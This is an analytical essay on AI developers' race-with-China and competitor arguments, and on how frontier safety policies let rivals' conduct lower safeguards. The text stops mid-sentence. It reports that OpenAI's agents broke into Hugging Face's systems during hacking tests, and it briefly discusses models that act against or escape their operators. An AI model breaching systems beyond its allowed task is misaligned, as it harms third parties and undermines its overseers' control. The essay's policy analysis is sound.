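# How AI developers' claims about competitive threats are tested, and whether regulators can check them

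## What do AI developers claim about their rivals, and what do they ask for?

Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence often argue that if lawmakers regulate them, or if they keep strict safety rules of their own, China or a less careful company will pull ahead. Sometimes they argue instead that somebody will build the technology whatever any one company or country decides. Such arguments have recurred in US technology policy since about 2017. Companies have used them to oppose safety laws, seek military contracts and ask for limits on chip exports, and officials have repeated them in strategies and orders. Some of these claims may well be true. They rest on statements of fact about what a rival can do, what it intends and how much a safety measure delays development. Outsiders can test these statements if they can get the evidence.

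Those who make claims about AI rivals are mostly frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. The best-known American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, and their Chinese competitors include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI. Safeguards are the tests, security measures, usage limits and pauses that a developer adopts to keep a model from causing serious harm. Many developers publish a frontier safety policy, which sets out the safeguards they apply as their models become more capable. Some of these policies contain a competitor clause, which lets the safeguards depend on what other developers do.

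Safeguards take time and money, so ordinary commercial rivalry already puts pressure on them. A theory about where AI is heading adds to that pressure. Many researchers expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people across most intellectual work, and some expect superintelligence, which would far surpass people, to follow soon after. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) uses the name "dominance doctrine" for the view that whoever builds such systems first wins everything. On this view, AI systems become good enough to do AI research themselves, and research speeds up because the supply of skilled humans no longer limits it. Each improvement brings the next one sooner, so a developer that crosses this threshold slightly ahead moves further ahead every month. Eventually the developer, or its government, turns the lead into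 weapons and industry that nobody can match, which strategists call a decisive strategic advantage. The doctrine also assumes that the operators keep control of what they have built. People who doubt that assumption think such a race may have no winner.

If the doctrine is right, a lead of a few months could decide the competition permanently. In a pitch deck reported by TechCrunch, Anthropic similarly told potential investors that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". States also have plainer reasons to compete, namely military power and economic growth. The US government can hinder rivals in a way that few other governments can. Training a frontier model takes large numbers of advanced chips, many of them designed by the American company Nvidia, and the government can use export controls (legal limits on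 what firms may sell abroad) to keep these chips from a rival.

### Three claims under one heading

The most familiar claim is about a foreign state. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in his essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, which Amadori and colleagues quote, that companies in democracies "must have better models than those in China if we want to prevail". Whether he is right depends on Chinese models, Chinese chips and the Chinese government's intentions. The natural remedies are to slow China down or speed America up.

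A claim about a less careful company differs from a claim about a foreign state because the company may answer to the same legislature as its rivals. Anthropic's constitution of January 2026, which describes how the company's Claude models should behave, justifies building a technology that the company considers dangerous on the basis that the alternative is to "cede that ground to developers less focused on safety". If this is true, it is a good reason for a careful company to stay in the business but a poor reason to leave the business unregulated, since a rule that binds every developer in the country would remove the careless company's advantage. The worry becomes an argument against domestic rules only when the careless company is beyond the reach of the law, and it is then the same as the claim about a foreign state.

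The same sentence of the constitution opens with the inevitability claim, "If powerful AI is coming regardless". This claim doesn't depend on a rival being dangerous. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry's power, subtitled its chapter on AGI "The Argument to End All Arguments". The subtitle is understandable, because refusing to build something that will exist anyway seems pointless. But even if powerful AI is bound to come, it may come in three years or in fifteen, and it may or may not be well tested.

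The claim of inevitability is also hard to reconcile with the claim about China. Anyone who asks for chip controls believes that American policy can delay a Chinese system, which means the timetable isn't fixed. The two claims are compatible only if developers specify which systems they mean. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a model of the costs and benefits of releasing AI openly, makes a useful distinction. Chip controls may slow the training of future models, but they cannot stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anybody can download, once it has finished the training.

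### From a Chinese plan to American chip controls

The fullest history of the US-China race argument is *When the Chips Are Down*, an unpublished study of April 2026 by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim. It follows the argument from speaker to speaker and sets each use beside the policy the speaker wanted and the speaker's ties to government. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the study for the claim that a race narrative has taken hold in the United States. Liu covers much of the same history for general readers in *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, published in Transformer. Her sources include newspaper advertisements, testimony to Congress, industry submissions, investment and staffing links, Chinese policy documents, and interviews with specialists on China.

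They find that technology companies used the race argument to promote an agenda that included export controls, military partnerships and lighter regulation. They also find that different clusters of companies, investors and foundations were close to the Biden and Trump administrations, each with its own idea of what winning meant. They conclude that the picture of a Chinese state racing towards AGI is a poor fit with China's published plans. This kind of evidence is good for establishing who said what and who stood to gain, but weaker for establishing cause. Liu writes that one cluster "appear[s] to have shaped" official thinking, but officials might have reached the same policies without any lobbying. A collection of cases in which companies invoked China also can't show how often they lobbied without doing so.

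Hashim and Liu, who criticise the race story, share a funder with some of the people who helped to build it. Liu's article discloses the links. The foundation Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the main funder of Transformer, the publication that Hashim edits, and also funds the Tarbell Center, where Liu is a resident journalist. It funded RAND and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, two research organisations in the network that the article describes around Biden's chip policy. It also once gave OpenAI 30 million dollars and has close ties to Anthropic.

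In July 2017, China's State Council announced that it wanted the country to lead the world in AI by 2030. *A Quantitative History of A.I. Research in the United States and China* (2020) recounts that some Americans took this as the start of a contest. The consultancy Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS soon compared the moment to the space race in a sponsored magazine article. Also in 2017, Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials about a Chinese AGI project and asked for billions of dollars.

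Mark Zuckerberg made the first prominent argument against regulation based on Chinese competition. Testifying to the Senate in 2018, after the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had harvested Facebook users' data, he said that restrictions on things like facial recognition would mean that "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors". By 2019 the AI Now Institute had flagged the growing use of the "AI arms race" framing and found that its most vocal proponents were in the technology industry and the defence establishment.

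Defence contractors warned about foreign competition in AI to seek public money. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Alex Karp of Palantir, which supplies software to armed forces, said that either America or its adversaries would own AI. Transformer sets these statements beside a Pentagon request for AI funds that rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, contracts worth up to $10 billion for Palantir, and a $249 million deal for Scale. The money followed the warnings, but this does not prove that the warnings produced it.

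In 2021 a federal commission led by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, asked for more public research money, five times the military spending on AI, closer ties between the Pentagon and commercial suppliers, and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. According to *A Costly Illusion of Control* in The Cairo Review, officials had at first worried about anyone misusing advanced AI, but in 2021 and 2022 their concern narrowed to China. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted the sale to China of advanced chips and the equipment for making them. Earlier measures had targeted particular firms, while these targeted the computing power behind frontier models in general, as *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) explains. Further rounds followed in 2023 and 2024.

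### The argument against AI laws

After ChatGPT made AI a subject for legislators, the argument about rivals entered debates over regulation. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a thematic analysis of Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, identifies an "AI nationalism" in them, the belief that American companies are doing necessary work for the country's values and interests. The argument was blunter outside the hearings. In 2024 California considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers to test powerful models for safety before releasing them. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a campaign website with the warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI".

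The most complete list of requests is in OpenAI's March 2025 submission to the Trump administration, which was then drafting an AI Action Plan. OpenAI argued that Trump's policies could keep democratic, American-led AI ahead of the "autocratic, authoritarian AI" of the Chinese Communist Party. By Transformer's count, the document mentions China more than 30 times and invokes it in every proposal. These proposals include faster construction of data centres, more government purchases of AI and freedom to train models on copyrighted works. OpenAI made its strongest claim about copyright, saying that if Chinese developers could use all data and American ones could not, "the race for AI is effectively over".

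That last claim assumes that copyright law would keep American developers from the data, that they could not license enough of it instead, and that the missing data would decide who leads. Each of these assumptions might be true, but none is a fact about China, so even complete knowledge of Chinese laboratories would not show whether OpenAI needed the exemption.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes a Senate hearing from May 2025 as an example of bipartisan race talk. The Republican Ted Cruz said that America "has to beat China in the AI race", the Democrat Maria Cantwell said much the same, and Altman asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". That spring, Congress also considered a proposal to bar states from regulating AI for ten years. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) documents the lobbying for it. The head of a trade association called the moratorium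 "important in the race against China", a lobbyist complained that a "fractured, state-by-state system will only slow us down", and advertisements warned against letting China get the upper hand.

The argument against separate state AI laws is partly reasonable, more so than its critics sometimes acknowledge. Fifty different sets of rules would cost something to follow, and a single federal law might be safer as well as simpler. But developers who repeat the slogans leave out how large that cost would be and whether they want one federal law or none.

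The campaign then grew. The American Edge Project, a policy group funded by Meta, ran Facebook and television advertisements about protecting "America's competitive edge". In August 2025, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a political fund that raised over $100 million and opposes policies that would "enable China to gain global AI superiority". In December, Trump signed an executive order against divergent state AI rules. California and New York had nonetheless passed AI laws. CERRE (2026), a European think tank on regulation, described the tension between the states and Washington as unresolved.

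By the spring of 2026, China had become an "all-purpose bogeyman against slowing down", according to *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* (Capelouto, 2026). Capelouto cites a WIRED report that a group backed by technology figures had paid influencers to make videos about the Chinese threat. Industry allies attacked Senator Bernie Sanders for sharing a panel on AI risk with two Chinese scholars. The head of the American Edge Project said that Chinese propaganda was meant to turn Americans against data centres, and that lawmakers who called for more regulation were falling for it. Rendall and colleagues report that in August Zuckerberg again recommended "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

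### Opposite requests from the same premise

DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, on the day of Trump's inauguration. Its performance alarmed Washington, and people soon spoke of AI's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite of 1957. Liu and Widder recount in *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged* (2026) that Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, repeated the phrase to his colleagues within days. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, concluded that the president had been right to scrap Biden's order on AI safety, while Amodei concluded that the United States should control chips more tightly.

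Nvidia, which sells the chips, opposes export controls. It called them "misguided" and argued that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. At a conference in September 2025, Amodei said that selling the chips to China was "mortgaging our future as a country". Lisa Su, who runs Nvidia's competitor AMD, replied there that she accepted controls on the most advanced chips but saw an opportunity in getting American technology to the world, according to Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025).

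Both sides argue from Chinese progress, but they disagree about what winning the race means. If it means reaching AGI first, every advanced chip in a Chinese data centre brings China closer to winning. If it means, in Sacks's words, that "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's", then selling chips to China keeps customers whom a ban would leave to Chinese chipmakers. The two sides also disagree about how controls work in practice. DeepSeek trained its models on the H800, a chip Nvidia made for the Chinese market to comply with earlier American rules. One can read this as a loophole that reduced the American lead, or as proof that Chinese engineers do well under restrictions. Phenomenal World (2025) leans towards the second reading and judges that the controls were at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as to have contained it. The example alone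 cannot settle the question, because nobody knows what DeepSeek would have done with no controls or with stricter ones.

Official policy has moved towards Nvidia's side. In May 2025, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind a Biden rule on the worldwide export of AI chips. The administration later planned to let Nvidia and AMD sell certain chips to China in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. In January 2026, the department replaced its presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports of chips up to the level of Nvidia's H200 to eligible Chinese buyers, according to *Who Does Withholding Delay?*. The administration was thus willing to let China buy better chips while repeatedly talking about beating it, which makes reasonable sense under Sacks's idea of the race but not under Amodei's.

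Amodei has since also used the premise to argue for slowing AI development, in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Democracies can slow down, he wrote, but their pacing "will be limited by the lead that US companies have" over authoritarian regimes. On this view the lead, which others cite as a reason to go faster, gives democracies time to work on safety, and tighter chip controls give them more. For *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. Without a number, the argument for slowing down can become an argument for going faster, because any lead can be judged too small to allow a slowdown.

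### Governments adopt the argument

Officials also took up these arguments. Axios reporters wrote that under Biden, every conversation with senior staff about AI came back to China. In 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Trump's Action Plan of July 2025 opens by stating that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI, then calls for fewer regulatory barriers, faster building and more military procurement. Vice President JD Vance has warned that an American pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.", meaning AI controlled by the People's Republic of China.

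In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, applied the same reasoning to the military when he ordered the armed forces to integrate AI into a range of systems. He stated that military AI would be a race in which speed wins, and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means the fit between what an AI system does and what its operators want, so Hegseth was accepting weapons and planning tools that sometimes act against their operators' intentions in order to have them sooner. This may be the right choice in some cases, since an army that fields a useful system years after its opponent can lose people too. But which risk is greater will differ between a logistics program and a system that selects targets, and a general rule that slowness is worse does not account for that difference.

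In 2018, after employees protested against its work on drone footage for the Pentagon, Google promised not to build AI for weapons. It deleted the promise from its AI principles in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who runs the company's AI laboratory, and James Manyika, a senior executive, explained the new principles in a company post. They cited "a global competition taking place for AI leadership" and said that democracies should lead it, but they named no rival and described no capability that anyone could check. Later that year the Pentagon awarded Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI up to 200 million dollars each, which *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) cites as a sign of the government's interest in their models.

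### What a speaker's interest proves

Nearly everyone making these claims gains if the audience believes them. Nvidia sells chips, Palantir and Scale sell to the military, OpenAI wants data and data centres, and Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers whose access to chips it wants to restrict. An academic review by He and Heeks of writing on an "AI cold war" lists criticisms of that narrative, including that it exaggerates China's capabilities and serves the commercial interests of technology firms and defence contractors.

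A company's interest in a claim does not make the claim false, but it does make the bare assertion weaker evidence, since the company would say the same thing whether or not it was true. Behaviour is not always a better guide. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in a 2024 essay that the free world's survival depended on reaching superintelligence first, and called for a trillion-dollar build-out of computing and energy. Soon afterwards he started a hedge fund that invests largely in energy companies, chips and data centres. A cynic could take the fund as a sign that the essay was a sales pitch, but someone who sincerely believed the essay would have made the same investments.

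Concessions from critics of the race idea carry more weight, because they count against the critics' own thesis. Arbel and Tokson reject the whole idea of a race but grant that an American lead is worth having. Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the race for decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction", but in the same paper, in a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, he allows that AI might at some point let a leader keep its advantage indefinitely. These concessions leave open the possibility that the developers' worry is justified.

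The claims differ a good deal in how easily they can be checked. Wang's statement that China was spending three times as much can be compared with budgets. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs to copy its abilities. It alleged more than 16 million exchanges through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. An auditor with access to Anthropic's records could count them. The warning that SB 1047 would hand China the lead came with no figure, date or explanation of how a testing requirement in California would do that.

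## How can a rival's conduct lower a company's own safeguards?

Developers' frontier safety policies also contain competitor clauses, which let a company lower its own safeguards in response to a rival's conduct. If a rival already sells a model that will help anybody make a biological weapon, a second company that refuses the same help may prevent very little harm, and it loses customers by refusing. But the clause also gives a company that wants to release a model quickly a respectable reason to do so, so it matters a great deal what the company must prove before using it.

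### OpenAI's clause of April 2025

The most detailed clause is in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of the company's frontier safety policy. OpenAI uses it to track three kinds of AI capability: helping with biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and speeding up AI research. A model reaches the High threshold if it significantly worsens an existing danger, and the Critical threshold if it creates an unprecedented one. The harms in question are thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release. A Critical model also needs them during development, and OpenAI commits to halting development until it has specified those safeguards.

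The clause covers only these three areas. OpenAI removed persuasion from the list in the same revision (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*), so the framework requires no safeguards against mass manipulation, whatever rivals do.

OpenAI may consider loosening its safeguards when another frontier developer has developed or released a High or Critical system without comparable protection. In its shorter public summary, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company mentions only a release. The difference matters because outsiders can examine a released model, while a model that only a rival's staff can use is largely a matter of rumour. Four conditions then apply:

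- OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that the rival has such a system and lacks comparable safeguards. It does not specify what evidence would be enough or require anyone outside the company to agree.
- It must judge that lowering its own safeguards "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". The framework gives no number for a meaningful increase and no date from which to measure one.
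- It must publicly acknowledge the adjustment. Outsiders can check this condition most easily, although OpenAI does not promise to name the rival or publish its assessment.
- It must remain more protective than the other developer and share information to validate that claim. It leaves open who would receive the information and how anyone would compare two different sets of safeguards.

OpenAI judges all four itself. Under the framework's general rules, a committee of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group assesses the evidence and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject it, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. The advisory group may ask independent experts for an opinion but doesn't have to.

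The condition that OpenAI stay more protective than its rival is meant to prevent a race to the bottom, but it would only partly do so. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 99 in 100 dangerous requests and a rival's stop 20. If the other conditions held, OpenAI could lower its rate to anything above 20. If the rival then fell to 10, OpenAI could lower its rate again. Two companies bound by this rule could not keep lowering their safeguards indefinitely in response to each other, since each would have to stay above the other. The danger comes from a rival that has made no such promise, which is also the kind most likely to trigger the clause. OpenAI also does not commit to restoring its safeguards if the rival later improves.

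The first condition may be the hardest to meet. In *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), OpenAI complained that it was making important safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". If so, OpenAI could not at present rigorously confirm that most of its rivals fall short. Open-weight models are an exception, since outsiders can test how easily their protections can be removed.

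A rival's conduct can also affect safeguards in a less visible way. When the advisory group decides whether the safeguards for an ordinary release are sufficient, OpenAI has it consider "the baseline risk from other deployments". The group reviews other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds, together with any public evidence of their safeguards. None of the four conditions applies to this step. The step can be read as background, with the competitor clause governing every real reduction. But the group could also conclude that a modest safeguard is sufficient because the baseline risk is already high, and OpenAI would then have no reduction to announce because it would not have formally lowered any safeguard.

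### Did the Hugging Face incident change it?

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, while being tested on their hacking ability, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The following month OpenAI promised to revise its policy, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) treated this as a rewrite. OpenAI's announcement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), describes stricter isolation of models during training, wider monitoring and a demand for more evidence that models behave as intended. These changes all add safeguards, and OpenAI did not mention the competitor clause.

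On 28 September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". It appears to have published no successor to the April 2025 version by early December, so the clause still has its original wording. A revision could easily affect the clause, because the new practices apply mainly to training, where a rival's safeguards are hardest to see. OpenAI will have to decide whether a competitor's supposed carelessness in training can excuse its own.

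### Anthropic's three versions

In the first version of its frontier safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed in September 2023 to put stricter safeguards in place before going further if a model reached certain levels of dangerous capability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) summarises the commitment as a promise "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that keep the risk acceptable. A company that keeps this promise has to stop training or deploying such models if it cannot build the safeguards.

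The 2023 policy had one narrow exception for the conduct of others. Anthropic could imagine loosening its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a rogue state was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent and AI would help to prevent it. A commercial competitor with poor safety practices would not have qualified. Anthropic would loosen the restrictions only in consultation with governments, and would make its case in public as far as it could.

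Anthropic rewrote the policy in October 2024. In its announcement, reproduced in the forum post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, the company said it was "maintaining our commitment not to train or deploy models" without adequate safeguards. But a footnote in the new policy qualified this commitment far more than the old emergency exception had. It said Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another frontier developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own models would then add little risk. If it lowered its requirements, it would also acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

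The two exceptions rest on different reasoning. In 2023 Anthropic wanted to be able to use powerful AI against an imminent threat, so a looser rule might have made the world safer. The 2024 footnote doesn't depend on any such benefit, only on someone else having already created most of the risk. Anthropic also went from planning to consult governments before acting to planning to lobby them afterwards. OpenAI published its clause six months later, with a similar rationale and more conditions.

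Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. In a post about the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons why the old structure no longer worked. First, its tests could not clearly show whether a model had crossed a threshold, so the evidence was too weak to persuade other companies or governments. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, some of the safeguards required at the highest levels were more than a single company could achieve. Anthropic cited a report in which RAND described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies.

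Anthropic therefore divided the policy in two. One part lists the measures it plans to take whatever others do, and the other sets out what it believes the whole industry should do as models become more capable. Anthropic dropped its promise to stop if the stronger safeguards were missing. Those safeguards now depend on rivals adopting them too, or on Anthropic being clearly ahead. According to Semafor's report *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

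If Anthropic is far ahead and its next model looks dangerous, it has time to spare and is expected under the policy to use it. If Anthropic and two other companies are within weeks of each other and at least one is careless, Anthropic may go ahead with the measures it can manage alone. The second situation is probably more dangerous, yet Anthropic is expected to do less in it. Anthropic would answer that stopping in that situation achieves little because the other two companies would carry on.

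The company also has to estimate its own lead, and deciding whether that lead is significant is as hard for the company as it was for the people Qian asked in Washington. Developers usually have reason to tell investors that they are ahead, but this clause gives them a reason to conclude that the race is close, because a company that estimated a large lead would have to slow down.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) covers these matters in an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, has an appendix with the same title, and the company's summaries of the versions in between list no change to it. The most relevant clarification came with version 3.1 in April, when Anthropic (2026) stated that it remains free to pause development whenever it thinks fit, even if the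 policy doesn't require it. Any company has that freedom, and stating it does not restore the earlier promise.

In November 2026, Anthropic adopted a shorter waiting period than its CEO, Dario Amodei, recommended for the industry. The period delays the use of a new frontier model to improve its successors. Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic adopted 14, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. If the longer period is right, the shorter one leaves some risk, which Anthropic accepts as long as other developers do not wait. Still, 14 days is more than any rule required, and Amodei said the company might lengthen the period.

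### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The other large American developers take rivals' conduct into account in different ways. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, presents some of its strongest measures as recommendations for the whole industry. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it said that such measures are worth much less to society if only one company takes them, and that its own adoption may depend on whether others do the same. Anthropic took a similar approach a year later. Google DeepMind did not set conditions like OpenAI's for deciding that others have fallen short.

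Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 defines a dangerous model as one that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, such as the spread of a biological weapon. If a rival's equally capable model is already on the market, Meta could conclude that its own enables nothing unique. It would then need no exception from its safeguards, because the model would not have reached the threshold that requires them.

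OpenAI based its criteria partly on Meta's framework but avoided this problem in one respect. It measures how much a model helps a novice build a biological weapon compared with the tools available in 2021. Because that baseline is fixed, a rival's release in 2026 cannot make an OpenAI model look less capable. The release can only affect OpenAI's later decision about which safeguards are enough.

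xAI stated some of its limits as numbers. Under its Risk Management Framework of August 2025, a model should answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions in tests for malicious use. A limit like this does not move when a competitor releases something worse. It can still be a poor limit, since everything depends on which questions are in the test, but at least an outsider with the test could tell whether xAI had met it.

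### Small additions to a growing risk

Most of these clauses rely on marginal risk, the risk that a model adds given the models others have already released. OpenAI uses the term as the heading of its clause. Considering marginal risk is sensible because a safeguard is useful only if it changes what happens, but it causes problems when several companies do it one after another.

Suppose that the chance of a severe AI-related disaster in a given year is 2 per cent, and that every company accepts any release that adds less than 1 percentage point to that risk. Five companies each release a model with weak safeguards that adds 0.9 points. These figures are invented, and the example simply adds the increases together.

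| Release | Risk before | Added by this release | Risk after | Total added since the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First developer | 2.0% | 0.9 points | 2.9% | 0.9 points |
| Second developer | 2.9% | 0.9 points | 3.8% | 1.8 points |
| Third developer | 3.8% | 0.9 points | 4.7% | 2.7 points |
| Fourth developer | 4.7% | 0.9 points | 5.6% | 3.6 points |
| Fifth developer | 5.6% | 0.9 points | 6.5% | 4.5 points |

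Every company passes its own test, but the total risk more than triples. If each release may add at most *t* to the risk, *n* releases may add as much as *n* times *t*, which has no upper limit as releases continue. A tolerance set as a share of the existing risk is worse in the long run, because it grows with the risk. Five increases of 10 per cent raise the risk by 61 per cent, so the sixth company may add more than the first could.

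OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the other developer would slow the rise in risk. If each company had to do a little better than the one before, the five might add 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 percentage points, and the risk would end at 5.5 per cent. If all five had kept strong safeguards and added only 0.1 points each, it would have ended at 2.5 per cent.

Measuring every release against the original 2 per cent would stop the growth, since the second developer would already fail. But this seems unfair to the second developer, whose model is no worse than the first, and it gives the whole allowance to whoever releases first. Someone has to divide a limit on the total among developers, and no company can do that for its competitors. Accumulation is therefore a reason for a common rule, and only partly a criticism of the fifth company to release.

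The example also assumes that each company adds risk separately, which is more plausible for some dangers than for others. A terrorist who wants help with a pathogen needs only one model that will provide it. If a capable open-weight model already does, the marginal risk from the fifth company's model doing the same may be close to zero. The developers' reasoning is strong in that case. It is weaker if the rival's model is less capable or hard to obtain, or if it is likely to be fixed within weeks, since the second company's looser safeguards may then remain after the reason for them is gone.

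The marginal-risk argument doesn't hold for a model that acts against its operators' intentions. If one company's system might escape control, a second company with an equally unreliable system adds its own risk of the same accident, however careless the first company is. OpenAI's framework distinguishes between safeguards against malicious users and safeguards against a misaligned model, but its competitor clause applies to both in the same words. A better clause would limit the marginal-risk argument to misuse and require the company to show that people who wanted to cause harm could in practice use the rival's model instead.

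### The dispute over version 3.0

Critics of Anthropic's 2026 rewrite, including researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), object that the company has a conflict of interest. It estimates the danger of its models, the quality of its rivals' safeguards and the size of its lead, and it profits if those estimates allow it to continue. Even an honest company can get them wrong when most of its staff want the same answer.

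Anthropic has dealt with part of this objection. It now publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, and in certain circumstances outside experts must review them with little or nothing blacked out. At first, Anthropic chose these reviewers itself. It says that since version 3.2, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects members of the company's board, must approve the choice and can also request a review. Reviewers with this access could test Anthropic's account of its own models, but they would be much less able to test its beliefs about OpenAI's or DeepSeek's models, because Anthropic doesn't have those companies' records.

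Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and is married to its president, has defended the rewrite. He argues, and GovAI's researchers partly agree, that an honest policy is better than a promise nobody would keep. A company that has promised to stop at a threshold but does not intend to will be tempted to find that it has not reached the threshold. The public then gets a false assurance as well as a dangerous model. If the company admits in advance that it will not stop alone, governments at least know not to rely on it to do so.

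Events just before the rewrite give this argument some support. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating entry-level AI research. It admitted that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than the company would like. A defender of the new policy can say that the old one was forcing Anthropic to give yes-or-no answers to questions its tests could not settle. A critic can reply that Anthropic abandoned the promise just as it was about to become a burden. The dates fit both accounts and can't by themselves show why the company changed its policy.

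Anthropic's old policy required it to stop training or releasing models that needed protection from the best state hackers until it had that protection. One company may be unable to provide such protection, but it can always stop, which makes Anthropic's point about impossible safeguards less convincing. The promise was unrealistic because of what Anthropic would lose by stopping, and because of the belief that others would take its place and behave worse. The defence of version 3.0 therefore depends on the competitive-threat claim being true, and Anthropic would need evidence about its rivals to support that claim.

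Amodei restated that belief in November 2026. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly on the grounds that authoritarian states must not build AI first. Amodei also wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, and that it had at many points given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. An auditor could check the claim about past sacrifices against the company's accounts and schedules, but outsiders could not tell when Anthropic was obliged to stop, because the promise sets no threshold.

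People are also more likely to notice when a company breaks a precise promise, an advantage that defenders of flexibility tend to undervalue. In October 2024, Anthropic reported that it had finished a round of tests three days after the deadline in its own policy, and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities. It judged the risk minimal, and was probably right. The company could report a three-day lapse only because the policy set a deadline. The revised policy extended the interval between tests from three months to six.

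Tying safeguards to rivals' conduct can also strengthen them. If several developers each promised to adopt a burdensome safeguard once the others did, and each could see what the others were doing, all of them might adopt it without anyone falling behind. Version 3.0 allows for this by naming the measures that Anthropic wants from the whole industry. OpenAI also argues for shared standards, so that more cautious companies are not put at a disadvantage. However, OpenAI's own clause lets it do less when a rival does less, without requiring it to do more when a rival does more.

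### Has anyone used such a clause?

No developer appears to have announced that it was lowering its safeguards because of a rival. For OpenAI, the lack of an announcement is reasonably good evidence that it hasn't done so, since its clause requires a public acknowledgement and its best-known decisions of August and September 2026 were pauses in its own work. But a rival's conduct can also influence an ordinary release through the baseline assessment without any announcement, so the lack of one is not evidence that this hasn't happened.

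For Anthropic, the silence means much less. Under the 2024 footnote, lowering a required safeguard would have been recognisable and would have come with an acknowledgement. Under version 3.0, Anthropic can go ahead without a measure it recommends to the industry and still be following its policy, so it has no exception to invoke. It has committed to describing the gaps between its own measures and those recommendations in its Risk Reports, and outsiders would have to look there for any effect of rivals' conduct on its safeguards.

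## What would have to be true for the threat to justify weaker safeguards?

A developer can defend weaker safeguards by arguing that its model adds little to the risk rivals have already created. A developer that cites a competitive threat goes further and claims that keeping the safeguards would do harm, because a dangerous rival would get ahead. That claim can be right only if weakening the safeguards changes who leads and the change is worth the added danger.

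*Mutually Assured Deregulation* breaks the case for deregulation into three assumptions: that a technological lead lasts, that regulation slows development, and that going faster makes a country safer on balance. The argument also depends on how close the rival is, what it wants, how it reacts and whether the two sides could agree to slow down. If the durability of a lead is treated as part of what makes coming second bad, there are six premises:

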